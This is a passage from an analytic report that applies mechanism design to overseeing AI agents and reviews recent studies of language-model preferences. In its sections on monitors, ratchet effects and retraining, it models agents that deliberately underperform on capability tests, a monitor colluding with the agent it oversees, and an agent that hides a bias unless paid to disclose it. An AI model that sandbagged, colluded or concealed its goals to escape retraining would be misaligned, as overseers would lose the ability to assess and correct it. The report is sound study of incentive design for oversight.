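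*Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) assumes that agents can make binding agreements. In the model, two people each place a high or low value on a public good. A government uses their reports of these values to decide how much of the good to provide and how much to tax each person. A third party can offer them a side contract that sets what they report and how they compensate each other.

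Without collusion, the government can provide the ideal amount and leave the two people no surplus, as in Cremer and McLean's auctions. But when the correlation between their values is weak, the tax must be very large when both report a high value, so two people with high values gain by agreeing that one will report a low value. Laffont and Martimort find that the government must leave people with high values some surplus to prevent such agreements. When the correlation is weak, it must also provide less than the ideal amount unless both values are high.

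Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, show that a principal can often prevent collusion by making its own payoff the same whatever the agents do. Suppose a buyer needs one of two suppliers to do a job, and each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In an ordinary auction, the lower bidder does the job and is paid the other's bid, which averages 2/3. If the suppliers collude, the one with the higher cost bids 1, so the buyer pays 1. In Che and Kim's scheme, the buyer instead pays a fixed 2/3 to the losing bidder, which then pays the winner the amount the winner bid. The suppliers' joint income is fixed and the one with the lower cost already does the work, so they gain nothing by colluding.

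With correlated types, this method fails for two agents. If each has two types, the payments must satisfy 12 equations, but there are only eight payments to choose. Adding a third agent with three types gives 36 payments to satisfy 29 equations. Che and Kim prove that with three or more risk-neutral agents, the principal can almost always get Cremer and McLean's full result even if all the agents collude. With exactly three agents, at least one must have more than two types.

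This does not fully solve the company's problem. The proof for correlated types does not cover agreements among only some of the agents. The total payment must also rise and fall with the outcome's value to the principal. In Che and Kim's model, that value depends only on a decision the principal can see, but the purchasing company would have to know what each project needed.

The agents may not need a binding agreement. The equilibrium in which both always report "0" needs no enforcement, so a single exchange of messages could be enough to establish it.

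### Types with the same beliefs but different preferences

Proposition 7 requires any two types of the same agent to have different beliefs about the other agents. Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, showed that full extraction relies on the related assumption that an agent's beliefs determine its preferences.

Suppose instead that purchasing agents with biases of 0 and 2 both think the other agent is unbiased with probability 0.8. The company scores either report using the same beliefs, so lying doesn't change an agent's expected score, and the score can't deter it. That leaves the single-agent problem, in which no premium kept both types honest. Two types could share the same beliefs if a late stage of training changed an agent's goals without changing its beliefs about other agents.

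Economists disagree about how common this problem is. *On the generic (im)possibility of full surplus extraction in mechanism design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) concludes that full extraction is almost always impossible. Its result applies to families of models that include every mixture of their members. If one model has two types with the same beliefs but different preferences, any mixture that includes that model, even with a small weight, has the same problem. *On the genericity of full surplus extraction in mechanism design* (2009) reaches the same conclusion without mixtures, as long as the number of types can vary.

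*Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction* (Chen and Xiong, 2013) reaches the opposite conclusion by using a topological definition of "almost always". Roughly, every model must have models that allow full extraction arbitrarily close to it. A set can meet this standard and still be small. For example, tiny intervals around every fraction between 0 and 1 come arbitrarily close to every number in that range, but their total length can be less than 0.01.

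For a company, the size of the difference in beliefs matters more than whether one exists. If two types both assign a probability of 0.500, Proposition 7 applies to a nearby model in which one of them assigns 0.501. But with M equal to 1, Λ would have to be 500,000.

### When the company does not know what the agents believe

Even if the types' beliefs differ widely, the company has to know those beliefs to calculate the scores. Suppose it assumes that each of the two purchasing agents is 80% confident that the other has the same bias, but each is only 70% confident. Honesty then raises an agent's expected score by 0.48 instead of 0.72. At the scale of 4.9, that increase is worth about 2.3, which is less than the 3.5 a biased agent gains by lying.

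A scale of 7.3 would restore honesty. But no scale works if the agents are only 50% confident, and below 50% a larger scale increases the reward for lying. A large Λ therefore protects the company if it has overestimated how strongly the agents' biases are related, but not if it is wrong about the direction of that relation.

In *Robust Implementation*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) look for mechanisms that work whatever the agents believe about one another. They repeatedly eliminate any message that is worse for an agent than some alternative, whatever the others do. A mechanism passes this test if all the remaining messages lead to the intended outcome, which also rules out unwanted equilibria. They find that such mechanisms exist in some settings if each agent's preferences do not depend too much on the others' private information.

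A peer score cannot pass this test on its own, because an agent's best report depends on what the others report. A robust mechanism can also enforce fewer rules, because it must make honesty optimal for each agent whatever type the others are. The company cannot do this for agents with biases of 0 and 2 if it wants correct orders from both.

Zhou (2025) takes an intermediate approach, studying a designer that knows how some parts of the agents' private information are distributed but not others. The unknown parts may include the agents' beliefs about one another. The designer judges each mechanism by its worst case, so a peer score would be of little use if it rewarded lying under some of the possible beliefs.

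### When obedience depends on indifference

The rewards in Proposition 7 leave an honest agent indifferent between all permitted actions only if the company knows the agent's payoff. If the company misjudges that payoff, the agent may disobey. Whether it can disobey depends on how many actions the company permits.

In the two-type example, the agents' reports leave each agent only one permitted action, so a misjudged payoff cannot lead an honest agent to disobey. Such an error can increase the gain from lying, but a larger Λ can offset the increase.

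Now suppose projects need either 0 or 1, and a purchasing agent reads the files correctly 90% of the time. An obedient agent might place either order for any project, so the company must permit both. The company cancels the payoff of an agent with a bias of 2, but this agent's bias is 2.1. The error leaves the agent preferring an order of 1 by 0.2, whatever it reads in the files, so it orders 1 every time and is wrong on half the projects.

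A larger Λ doesn't help, because the score depends on the report, not the order. The graded rewards from the single-agent case are much safer because, at 90% accuracy, they tolerate an error in the bias of up to 0.4. The company can still use a peer score to keep reports honest.

### When the company can observe the state

The rewards in Proposition 7 can also depend on the true state. Suppose the company finds out what each project needed, and the agents know this when they order. Then peer scores add nothing to a rule that only requires correct orders, because the company can reward each correct order directly, without asking the agents about themselves.

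Reports are more useful when each agent has only part of the information. In the two-type example, a type H agent thinks the state is 1 with probability 2/3, while a type L agent knows it is 0. The company needs both reports to work out the state before the agents act. But because it observes the state later, it can score each report against the state instead of against the other agent's report.

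Either type then loses 8/9 of Λ by lying, compared with 2/9 under the peer score. The same scale can therefore deter lies four times as profitable. An agent's best report also no longer depends on what the other agent says, so the false equilibria disappear.

Peer scores are still useful when types differ in their expectations about other agents but not about the state, as with the two purchasing agents that may be biased. They are also useful when the company never observes the state, but then they cannot implement some feasible rules, as with the agent that wants the opposite of what each project needs.

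### Coupled rewards for agents with opposite biases

A company can sometimes correct its agents' biases without asking them for reports. Bergemann and colleagues study two agents who both know the amount a project needs, θ, and each choose an amount. The company wants both amounts to equal θ, but it observes neither θ nor the agents' biases and knows only how the two biases are related. Under *coupled rewards*, each agent's reward depends on the difference between the two amounts, D = a₂ − a₁.

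Suppose the company knows that the biases are equal and opposite. The construction then gives each agent a penalty of

(1 − η)D²/2η,

where η is a small positive number that the company chooses. With η = 0.1, the penalty is 4.5D², and the agents' best choices are

a₁ − θ = b₁ + 4.5D

a₂ − θ = b₂ − 4.5D.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives D = (b₂ − b₁)/10. If the biases are 0.2 and −0.2, D is −0.04, so the first agent orders 0.02 too much and the second 0.02 too little. The company's total loss falls from 0.08 to 0.0008.

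Adding the equations shows that the agents' average error equals their average bias. The penalty moves the two amounts closer together, and they end up near θ only because the biases cancel. If both biases are 0.2, the agents already agree, so they incur no penalty, both order 0.2 too much, and the loss stays at 0.08.

Proposition 8 covers other relationships between the biases, provided that one agent's bias determines the other's, the two have opposite signs unless both are zero, and a larger bias in either direction for one agent goes with a larger opposite bias for the other. The company can then choose rewards that produce a single equilibrium, with a total loss of η²(b₂ − b₁)²/2, which it can make as small as it likes by reducing η. For example, if the first agent's bias is always twice the size of the second's and η is 0.1, the first agent's penalty is 6.2D² and the second's is 2.8D².

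Unlike peer scores, coupled rewards involve only small payments in equilibrium. In the example with equal and opposite biases, each agent pays a penalty of 0.0072. With η = 0.01, the penalty formula rises to 49.5D², but the agents agree so closely that each pays only about 0.0008.

Collusion is also less of a threat. If the agents in the example agreed to maximise their combined payoff, each would order an amount only about 0.01 away from what the company wants. But if one agent could dictate the agreement, it would make both order the amount it prefers, and the loss would return to 0.08.

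The main difficulty is finding agents with opposite biases. Two agents from the same developer may well have similar biases, which suits a peer score but makes coupled rewards useless. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how best to couple rewards when one agent's bias does not determine the other's.

### A weaker monitor for a stronger agent

A company might also have an AI system that cannot do the purchasing itself but can detect a stronger agent's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning. Bergemann and colleagues call the weaker system the *monitor* and the stronger one the *actor*. The monitor learns the actor's bias, b, but not what the project needs, θ. The monitor also has its own bias, w, so it wants the actor to order θ + w. They compare three powers the company could give the monitor.

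- **Approval.** The monitor either lets the actor order freely or rejects it, in which case the company orders 0.5. Some AI control schemes similarly use a trusted model to decide whether to accept an untrusted model's work.
- **Permission sets.** The monitor decides which amounts the actor may order, much as some systems restrict an agent's tool calls.
- **Reward design.** The monitor chooses a reward for each amount, much as one model's feedback can determine another's training rewards.

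Giving the monitor more power never hurts the monitor, but it may hurt the company. Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the actor's is either 0 or 0.3. Proposition 9 gives the company's average losses.

| Monitor's power | Loss if the actor's bias is 0 | Loss if the actor's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 0.090 |
| Permission sets | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Reward design | 0.010 | 0.010 |

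If the monitor can only approve or reject actors, it approves both, because a fixed order would be worse for it. If it can choose permission sets, it caps the biased actor's order at 0.9 but also makes the unbiased actor order at least 0.2, because the monitor itself wants slightly too much. If it can design rewards, it makes either actor order exactly θ + 0.1.

Approval is best for the company if the probability that the actor is biased is below about 0.09. Permission sets are best between about 0.09 and 0.12, and reward design is best above that. The monitor's bias has the opposite effect. If the actor is biased with probability 0.05, the company should allow reward design when w is below about 0.06, permission sets when w is between 0.06 and 0.08, and only approval when w is above 0.08.

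This comparison leaves out a single cap set by the company, as in Proposition 4. If the actor is biased with probability 0.1, a cap of about 0.905 gives an average loss of 0.0066, while the best of the three powers gives 0.0087. With this monitor, the company's own cap is always better than approval or permission sets. Reward design is better than the cap only when the probability of bias exceeds about 0.15.

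Proposition 10 shows that the company can do better still by limiting the monitor to a menu of reward schedules, one for each possible bias of the actor. The company only needs to know the largest bias the monitor could have. If the monitor reports a bias of b̂, the schedule has these parts:

1. For orders between 0 and 1, the reward is −2b̂ times the amount. This exactly cancels a bias of b̂, so if the report is true, the actor orders θ.
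2. The actor may also order one amount far above 1, with a reward that makes this attractive only if the monitor has understated the bias and the project needs a lot.
3. It may order one amount far below 0, with a reward that makes this attractive only if the monitor has overstated the bias and the project needs little.
4. All other orders are off limits.

Suppose the two extreme orders are 1.8 and −0.8, where a negative order means selling capacity. The actor's bias is 0.3 and the monitor's is 0.1. The monitor would like to report the actor's bias as 0.2, so that the actor would order θ + 0.1. But the actor would then order 1.8 on projects that need more than 0.9, and the monitor's average loss would be 0.056. Its average loss is 0.01 if it reports the true bias of 0.3, so it does that. The actor then orders exactly what each project needs, and the company loses nothing.

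The extreme orders deter a monitor acting alone, but not one that can make a deal with the actor. If the actor promised never to order 1.8, the monitor could report 0.2 and get almost exactly what it wants. The actor would gain too, because the lower report would reduce the penalty on each unit it orders and leave some of its bias in place.

The menu also increases the company's loss from honest mistakes. If the monitor misreads the actor's bias as 0.25 instead of 0.3, the actor orders 1.8 for the 5% of projects that need more than 0.95. The company's average loss is then 0.036, compared with 0.002 for the same mistake without the extreme orders.

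## Keeping promises after the agent's type is known

Most of the mechanisms described so far depend on the company keeping to the announced rules even after it learns which agent it has. But an honest report often gives the company a reason to change them.

The two equally common agents in the cap model, with capabilities of 0.8 and 1, share a cap of about 0.745. Once the stronger agent has scored 1, the company knows that the agent's bias is 0.3 and would rather set a cap of 0.7. Switching would lower the company's average loss by only 0.0006 but raise the agent's by 0.015, about 26 times as much, so an agent that expects the switch will underperform.

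### The ratchet effect

Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied it in centrally planned economies, where factories produced less than they could because high output one year could bring a more demanding target the next. In their model, a firm with high or low productivity works for two periods under a planner who cannot promise how the terms will change. They find that the firm sometimes hides its productivity, and that the planner may have to distort the first period's terms to get the firm to reveal it. Typically, the planner offers a higher bonus per unit of output than would be best in a single period.

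The problem is worse when productivity can take any value in a range. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1985) consider a regulator that sees a firm's costs but not its efficiency or effort. A regulator that knows the firm's efficiency leaves it no profit. Laffont and Tirole prove that if the regulator cannot commit, no first-period scheme can make every type of firm reveal itself. Their proof compares two small lies, using δ for the value today of one unit of profit next period.

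- **The firm poses as less efficient.** If it overstates its underlying cost by a small amount x, the regulator will allow it x too much next period. That is worth δx today, so the lie must lower the firm's first-period profit by at least δx.
- **The firm poses as more efficient.** Next period's terms would then be too harsh, so the firm quits and gets nothing. An honest firm also gets nothing next period, so the lie must not raise first-period profit at all.

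A small lie about cost changes first-period profit at the same rate in either direction. If overstating cost by x lowers profit by δx, understating cost by x raises profit by δx, so no scheme can deter both lies. A regulator that pays efficient firms enough to be honest will also attract slightly less efficient firms, which take the payment and leave.

Certificates can break this deadlock for AI agents. In the cap example, suppose the company makes no promise about caps and will set 0.7 after a score of 1 and 0.8 after a score of 0.8. The stronger agent would gain about 0.0303 per project by underperforming on the test. A reward of 0.031 for scoring 1, given at the time of the test, is enough to keep it honest, and the weaker agent cannot reach that score to claim it. If the cap applies to ten projects, the reward has to be ten times as large. The company only has to commit to giving the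 reward immediately, but it needs graded rewards, and the method fails for reports of bias that no test can confirm.

Laffont and Tirole also show that a regulator that could commit should promise the same terms in both periods, ignoring what it learns about the firm in the first. A contract with different terms in each period gives the firm the same expected payoff as a lottery between the two sets of terms. Because each extra unit of effort is harder for the firm than the last, the firm and the regulator together do better with the average of the two.

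They give two reasons why such promises often fail. A government cannot bind its successors. And since no contract can describe every future task, somebody must have discretion, and can use it against those who have revealed information. They quote an observation that factory workers on piece rates held back because they did not trust management to keep paying high rates to the fastest. A company's promise to a purchasing agent is open to the same doubts, since managers change and this year's rules may not cover next year's tools.

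### Changes that both sides want

A promise can also fail because both sides would prefer to drop it. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* describes a firm whose choice of employment level reveals its private information to its insurer. To keep the firm honest, the contract sometimes requires inefficiently low employment later. Once the firm has revealed its information, both can gain by changing that term. But if the firm expects the change, the contract no longer gives it a reason to be honest.

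The earlier example from Gan and Li has the same weakness. To make skilled negotiators reveal offer B, which the company prefers, the company accepts offer A only one time in three when A is presented alone. Each time it refuses, both sides would be better off if it accepted. If they can agree to reverse the refusal, skilled negotiators will hide B, and the company's average payoff will fall from about 4.44 to 4.

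Concern for its reputation could make the company keep its promise. Suppose it faces a new agent each period, and later agents stop believing it once it breaks the rule. If it accepts A when it should have refused, it gains 4 now but loses about 0.44 in every later period. It will refuse only if it values each period's payoff at least 90% as much as the previous period's. Later agents must also be able to check that the company refuses two times in three, which is hard to do from a short record.

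### When commitment adds nothing

The company can sometimes do without commitment because its best response to what agents choose to reveal gives the same result as commitment would. Bergemann and colleagues cite two papers on this. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) ask when voluntary disclosure of evidence can produce the same outcome as a reward rule the principal has committed to, and Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) extend the idea to a broader class of problems.

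The two-agent cap example shows how this can happen. Suppose the company promises nothing and sets whatever cap it prefers after seeing the score.

1. The stronger agent expects a cap of 0.7 if it scores 1, so it scores 0.8.
2. The weaker agent also scores 0.8, the most it can.
3. The company knows that a score of 0.8 could come from either agent. Its best cap for an equal mixture is 0.745, so it sets that.
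4. The stronger agent prefers 0.745 to 0.7 and has no reason to change its score.

Both agents get the same cap as under commitment, and the company's average loss is the same. The stronger agent underperforms, but the company allows for this.

The result depends on both agents wanting a looser cap, whatever their type, and on the company's best cap for a mixed group lying between the caps it would set for each agent separately. These conditions fit an AI agent if only permissions are at stake and every type wants more of them. They fit poorly if some types would rather avoid a task and so prefer tighter limits. They also fail in the example with offers A and B, where the company has to refuse an offer it would like to accept.

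Even where the conditions hold, only the caps are the same with and without commitment. With commitment, the company learns that the stronger agent has a capability of 1, which it otherwise never finds out. A purchasing department may not care, but for a developer that wants to know what its model can do, a test that doesn't reveal this fails to serve its main purpose.

### Contracts over many periods

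If the company can commit for a long time, it can use future permissions as rewards. In *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, Tian lets the agent's type change between periods. Each period follows the same order as the one-period model, but the company sees only a public outcome, such as a bill, which may not reveal the action. Later rules can depend on the whole public record.

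Tian's dynamic revelation principle extends the one-period proof. The direct mechanism keeps a running record of the messages that the reported types would have sent in the original mechanism, and responds as the original would have. The company can therefore limit its search to rules under which the agent is honest and obedient in every period. Under mild conditions, it also does not have to check every long-term plan of deception and needs only to verify the following in each period.

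- **Obedience:** after an honest report, the recommended action gives the agent the highest total of present and expected future payoffs.
- **Honesty:** no false report, even when followed by the best available action, gives the agent more, assuming it is honest and obedient from the next period on.
- **Promise consistency:** the future payoffs in these comparisons are the ones that the later rules actually deliver.

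For example, a company can deter overspending using only permissions. Suppose an agent would gain 2 by overspending today. The company detects overspending in the accounts half the time and then withdraws access that would be worth 5 to the agent next period. If the agent values next period's payoffs at 90% of today's, it expects to lose 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25 by overspending, which is more than it would gain, so it obeys.

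Promise consistency is a condition on the contract's arithmetic and does not ensure that the company will keep its word. Tian assumes that the company commits at the start to rules for the whole relationship, and leaves limited commitment to later work.

Under that assumption, Tian separates three losses to the principal, measured against what it could achieve if it knew the type and could dictate the action. The *information rent* is the payoff the agent must receive to report its type truthfully. The *verification rent* can arise when agents can only understate their type. For the agent to be honest, its payoff must then rise with its type at a minimum rate rather than an exact one, and anything above the minimum is an additional rent. The *cost of hidden action* is the value of the behaviour the principal must give up because it cannot enforce it.

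Tian applies this to *staged autonomy*, in which an agent gets more control over time. The agent's type, η, is the value it places on a unit of control, such as a larger computing budget. It starts anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. Each later type is a fraction ρ of the one before plus a random shock. The principal chooses how much control to grant and recommends how intensively to use it. Because the type is private, the principal reduces control in period t by

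[γ/(γ − β²)] × (1 − η₁) × ρ^(t−1),

where η₁ is the initial type, β measures how much intensive use adds to the value of control, and γ measures how costly it is for the agent to depart from its usual intensity. The table uses γ = 1, β = 0.5, ρ = 0.5 and a usual intensity of 0.3, for an agent whose type happens to stay at 0.6. In the last column, the principal's rewards for intensive use cannot exceed 0.4 per unit.

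| Period | Control if the principal knows the type and dictates the action | Control if the type is private | Control if the action is also hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The first reduction halves each period because the agent's initial type predicts its later types less and less well. The agent knew no more than the principal about the later shocks when they agreed on the contract, so it can demand no rent for them. If types hardly changed, the reduction would hardly fade. Similarly, Laffont and Tirole's best contract with a fixed type repeats the same terms. The reduction for hidden action appears only in period 3, when the agent has so much control that the permitted rewards can no longer produce the intensity the principal wants.

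The agent gains control here because old information loses its value, without having to show that it is trustworthy. This differs from the reason behind the common advice to give an AI agent more freedom as it builds up a good record. The agent starts with less control only because the principal pays rents in money and the agent can refuse the contract. If rewards cost the principal nothing, as Bergemann and colleagues assume, the principal has no such reason to limit the agent's control at the start.

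Another of Tian's applications shows how a test's later use affects the result. A higher score makes the agent less likely to be deployed later, but scoring below its capability incurs a small cost that grows with the square of the shortfall. The agent's best shortfall is δBων, where δ is its discount factor, B the value of deployment, ω the probability that the score affects the decision, and ν the fall in the chance of deployment per point scored. With δ = 0.9, B = 2 and ν = 0.3, an agent with a capability of 0.8 scores 0.26 if the company always uses the score, 0.53 if it uses it half the time and 0.8 if it never does.

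The shortfall is the same for every agent unless it reaches zero, so a company that knew B could add the shortfall back and recover the true capability. That would not work if agents valued deployment differently. If deployment instead goes to the better of two performers, the incentive reverses. With the same δ and B, when each extra point raises an agent's chance of deployment by 0.25, both agents put in 0.45 of costly effort, although they receive no immediate reward.

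### Who may change the rules

Lynne Kiesling, an economist who works on electricity markets, raises a different objection in her newsletter Knowledge Problem. If a designer evaluates a mechanism once and then leaves it alone, nothing corrects the designer's mistakes. She prefers a feedback system that continually compares results with a target and acts to close the gap. Her example is a market in which household devices bid for electricity every few minutes. If too many bid for power at once, the price rises and demand falls. In a year-long trial with over a hundred households, those on real-time prices saved 27% on their bills and cut peak demand by 15 to 17%, while the local network stayed within a limit that varied between 500 and 1,500 kilowatts.

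Tian's contracts partly answer this objection, because they allow an agent's permissions to change according to a procedure announced at the start. Freixas and colleagues cite a 1979 result by Holmström that the revision procedures in a Soviet incentive scheme generally did better than fixed targets, provided the planner committed to them in advance.

But no procedure covers events that its designer did not foresee, and Kiesling argues that somebody must have the authority to change the rules when conditions change. That same discretion produces the ratchet effect. It does little harm in her electricity market, because one household's bid barely moves the price and the household has little to gain by disguising its needs. A company with one purchasing agent, by contrast, would revise the rules based on that agent's own behaviour. The company could reduce the danger by allowing revisions in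 response to supplier prices or newly discovered security flaws, but not to what the agent has reported about itself.

### Promising an AI system that disclosure is safe

The most difficult promise may be a promise not to retrain. Suppose an agent has a hidden bias, and retraining would mean a loss of 9 in present value, judged by the agent's current preferences. The developer asks the agent to disclose the bias and promises not to retrain it. Disclosure would show the developer how to set the agent's permissions and perhaps how the bias arose. If the agent assigns probability q to the developer keeping the promise, and expects to escape retraining by staying silent, it will disclose only for a reward of at least 9(1 − q).

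The size of the reward also depends on its timing. If the developer gives the reward later, and the agent expects the developer to keep both promises or neither, the reward has to be 9(1 − q)/q.

| Probability that the developer keeps its word | Reward needed, paid at disclosure | Reward needed, paid later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 36 |

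Better detection can take the place of trust. If a silent agent has a probability d of being found out and retrained anyway, the reward needed at disclosure falls to 9(1 − q − d). At q = 0.8, a 20% chance of detection makes the reward unnecessary.

An unbiased agent has little to fear from retraining, so it could claim a bias to collect the reward. Asking the agent to demonstrate its bias does not help, since an unbiased agent can overspend on request. The developer could instead reward only evidence that already exists, such as past orders that the agent inflated without anyone noticing. An unbiased agent would have none to show. However, if agents know about the offer in advance, they have a reason to inflate some orders so that they have something to disclose.

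The developer also has to estimate q. In *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026) study a related case, in which the agent has a mistaken view of how its actions affect its environment. In their simulations, the principal had to offer such an agent larger payments than one with a correct view. But the principal paid out less, because the outcomes that earned the payments occurred less often than the agent expected, and it ended up better off. A principal can therefore profit when an agent overvalues its promises, so it has little reason to correct the mistake. They also propose that the principal learn the agent's view from its responses to a series of contracts, assuming that the agent simply chooses its best response to each one. An agent that foresaw how the principal would use its responses might distort them, as the factories did with their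 output.

Language models learn from published text, so a developer's public record could affect how much they act as if its promises are reliable. Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy, effective from 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had made that pledge to the public, not to its models, and it announced the change openly. But a promise not to retrain a model could also become harder to keep when competitors move ahead. An agent has more reason to believe in a reward it receives at disclosure than in a promise that other companies' actions could make harder for the developer to keep.

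## Checking the assumptions against present AI systems

The mechanisms described so far work only if the agent's preferences stay the same between the test and the job, rewards change what it does, it knows that its report has consequences, and prohibitions actually stop it. A company can check each of these assumptions before it relies on a contract. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports some of them much better than others.

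### Coherent choices

A payoff function can describe an agent's choices only if they contain no cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models for cycles by asking each to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models produced one in less than 1%.

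They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their formula, the probability that a model chooses x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model chooses the better one 84% of the time. The formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, as the proof of the revelation principle assumes.

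When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a different sum later, its choices followed a hyperbolic discount curve, as people's often do, rather than the constant discount rate usually assumed in models of contracts over many periods. An agent that discounts this way may plan to obey next month but prefer not to when the time comes.

These models only stated their preferences. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, even the largest models named their highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time.

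In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose one of two questions to answer, or one of two pieces of professional work to start, and then do the task they chose. On the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles in their choices, with a correlation of −0.67. But some models tended to pick the first option, or the second, regardless of what it was. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and only −0.25 for the professional work, and the latter could easily be due to chance.

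They found that models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of this effect implies that, other things equal, a model would pick the more comfortable question about 86% of the time. These preferences don't look much like a wish to spend more. A purchasing agent that had them might skip a dull comparison of quotes, or not tell a manager that a project is a bad idea, and a spending cap would not prevent either.

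The models also had similar preferences among question types, with a correlation of 0.79 between the rankings of a typical pair. This makes coupled rewards less promising, because they need agents with opposite biases.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared every version with the same 30 other statements. If a model's values are coherent, a better version should never win less often than a worse one. The table shows how often this held across all seven versions.

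| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere counts as a failure. But it is close to what a contract requires, because a reward makes an option more attractive and the company relies on the agent then choosing it at least as often as before. Coherence did not rise steadily with model size, so a company can't assume that a larger model will pass.

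### The same agent under a different prompt

Bergemann and colleagues treat an agent's preferences as those it shows under given instructions. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's preferences depend on the instructions. They asked five models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 50, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

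Each model's broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed across the five contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between its rankings in any two. Still, 61% of outcomes changed places between at least two contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed even more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the study, had the largest median ratio, at 3.68.

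The trade-off rate determines how large a reward must be. In an earlier example, an agent with a bias of 0.4 followed its plan if the bonus for a small order was between 0.12 and 0.84. If a different prompt made the agent's own valuations count for 2.47 times as much relative to the bonus, the range would become 0.30 to 2.07. A bonus of 0.5 would work under both prompts, but 0.2 would work only under the first. If the shift were more than sevenfold, no single bonus would work under both. For one pair in ten, the shift was about 22-fold or more, although some of these figures may come from dividing by a utility close to zero.

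A change of prompt can also make a contract fail without any lie, because the theory assumes that an agent's type stays the same between reporting and acting. Suppose an agent has no bias under the test prompt but a bias of 2 under the prompt it gets at work. It truthfully reports "0", and the company gives it the reward schedule for unbiased agents. On projects that need 0 or 1, it orders 1 every time. Rewards for honesty can't fix this, because the agent's report was honest.

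The company should therefore measure preferences under the prompt the agent will have at work. It should also reword the questions without changing the context, to see how much of the variation is noise. In a related experiment on countries, Trhlik and colleagues found that, for one model, rewording produced significant differences in 10% of comparisons, while changing the context did so in 37%. A neutral prompt is not a safe default, because in the experiment with 50 outcomes only the Reddit post gave results further from the other contexts than the neutral prompt did.

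*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) recommends a similar audit, repeated with new items and prices, before anyone relies on a model's numbers. It adds that consistent answers can still be wrong. A model that always values a discount at $500 is consistent even if the people it is meant to represent would value it at $50.

### Do rewards change behaviour?

An agent can rank outcomes consistently without working any harder to get the ones it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models over outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The researchers told them in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome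 if their work won. AI judges compared the work in pairs without seeing the promised outcomes.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do well, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class", or "you are skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

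The confidence interval for the first figure runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect on quality was small. The second figure shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. The last figure shows that the promised outcome could affect the quality of the models' work. They did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, probably because their developers had trained them not to help with such causes.

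*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested a more direct promise. Two models did 60 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings and planning projects, under either a neutral prompt or one that tied the agent's "bonus and continued employment" to success. With a small model and one attempt per task, the success rate was 90% under the neutral prompt and 87% under the incentive prompt. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.62). Nearly all the failures were on the 15 scheduling tasks, though, so the experiment had little room to detect an improvement.

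Su also reports that success on the scheduling tasks rose from 60% to 100% under what the paper calls an allocation policy. This policy sent the more valuable tasks to a different, more expensive model with a larger reasoning budget, checked the answers and allowed a second attempt. The gain shows that a better model with a retry makes fewer mistakes, not that an agent responded to an incentive. The abstract gives p = 0.008 for the scheduling result, but in the body that figure is for the gain across all 60 tasks under the prompt about bonuses.

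The paper's other results come from a simulation in which a full system of bonuses, promotions and audits more than doubled the value produced per unit of computing cost. Su programmed the simulated agent to choose its effort according to its rewards, so, as Su acknowledges, the simulation could not show whether real models do the same.

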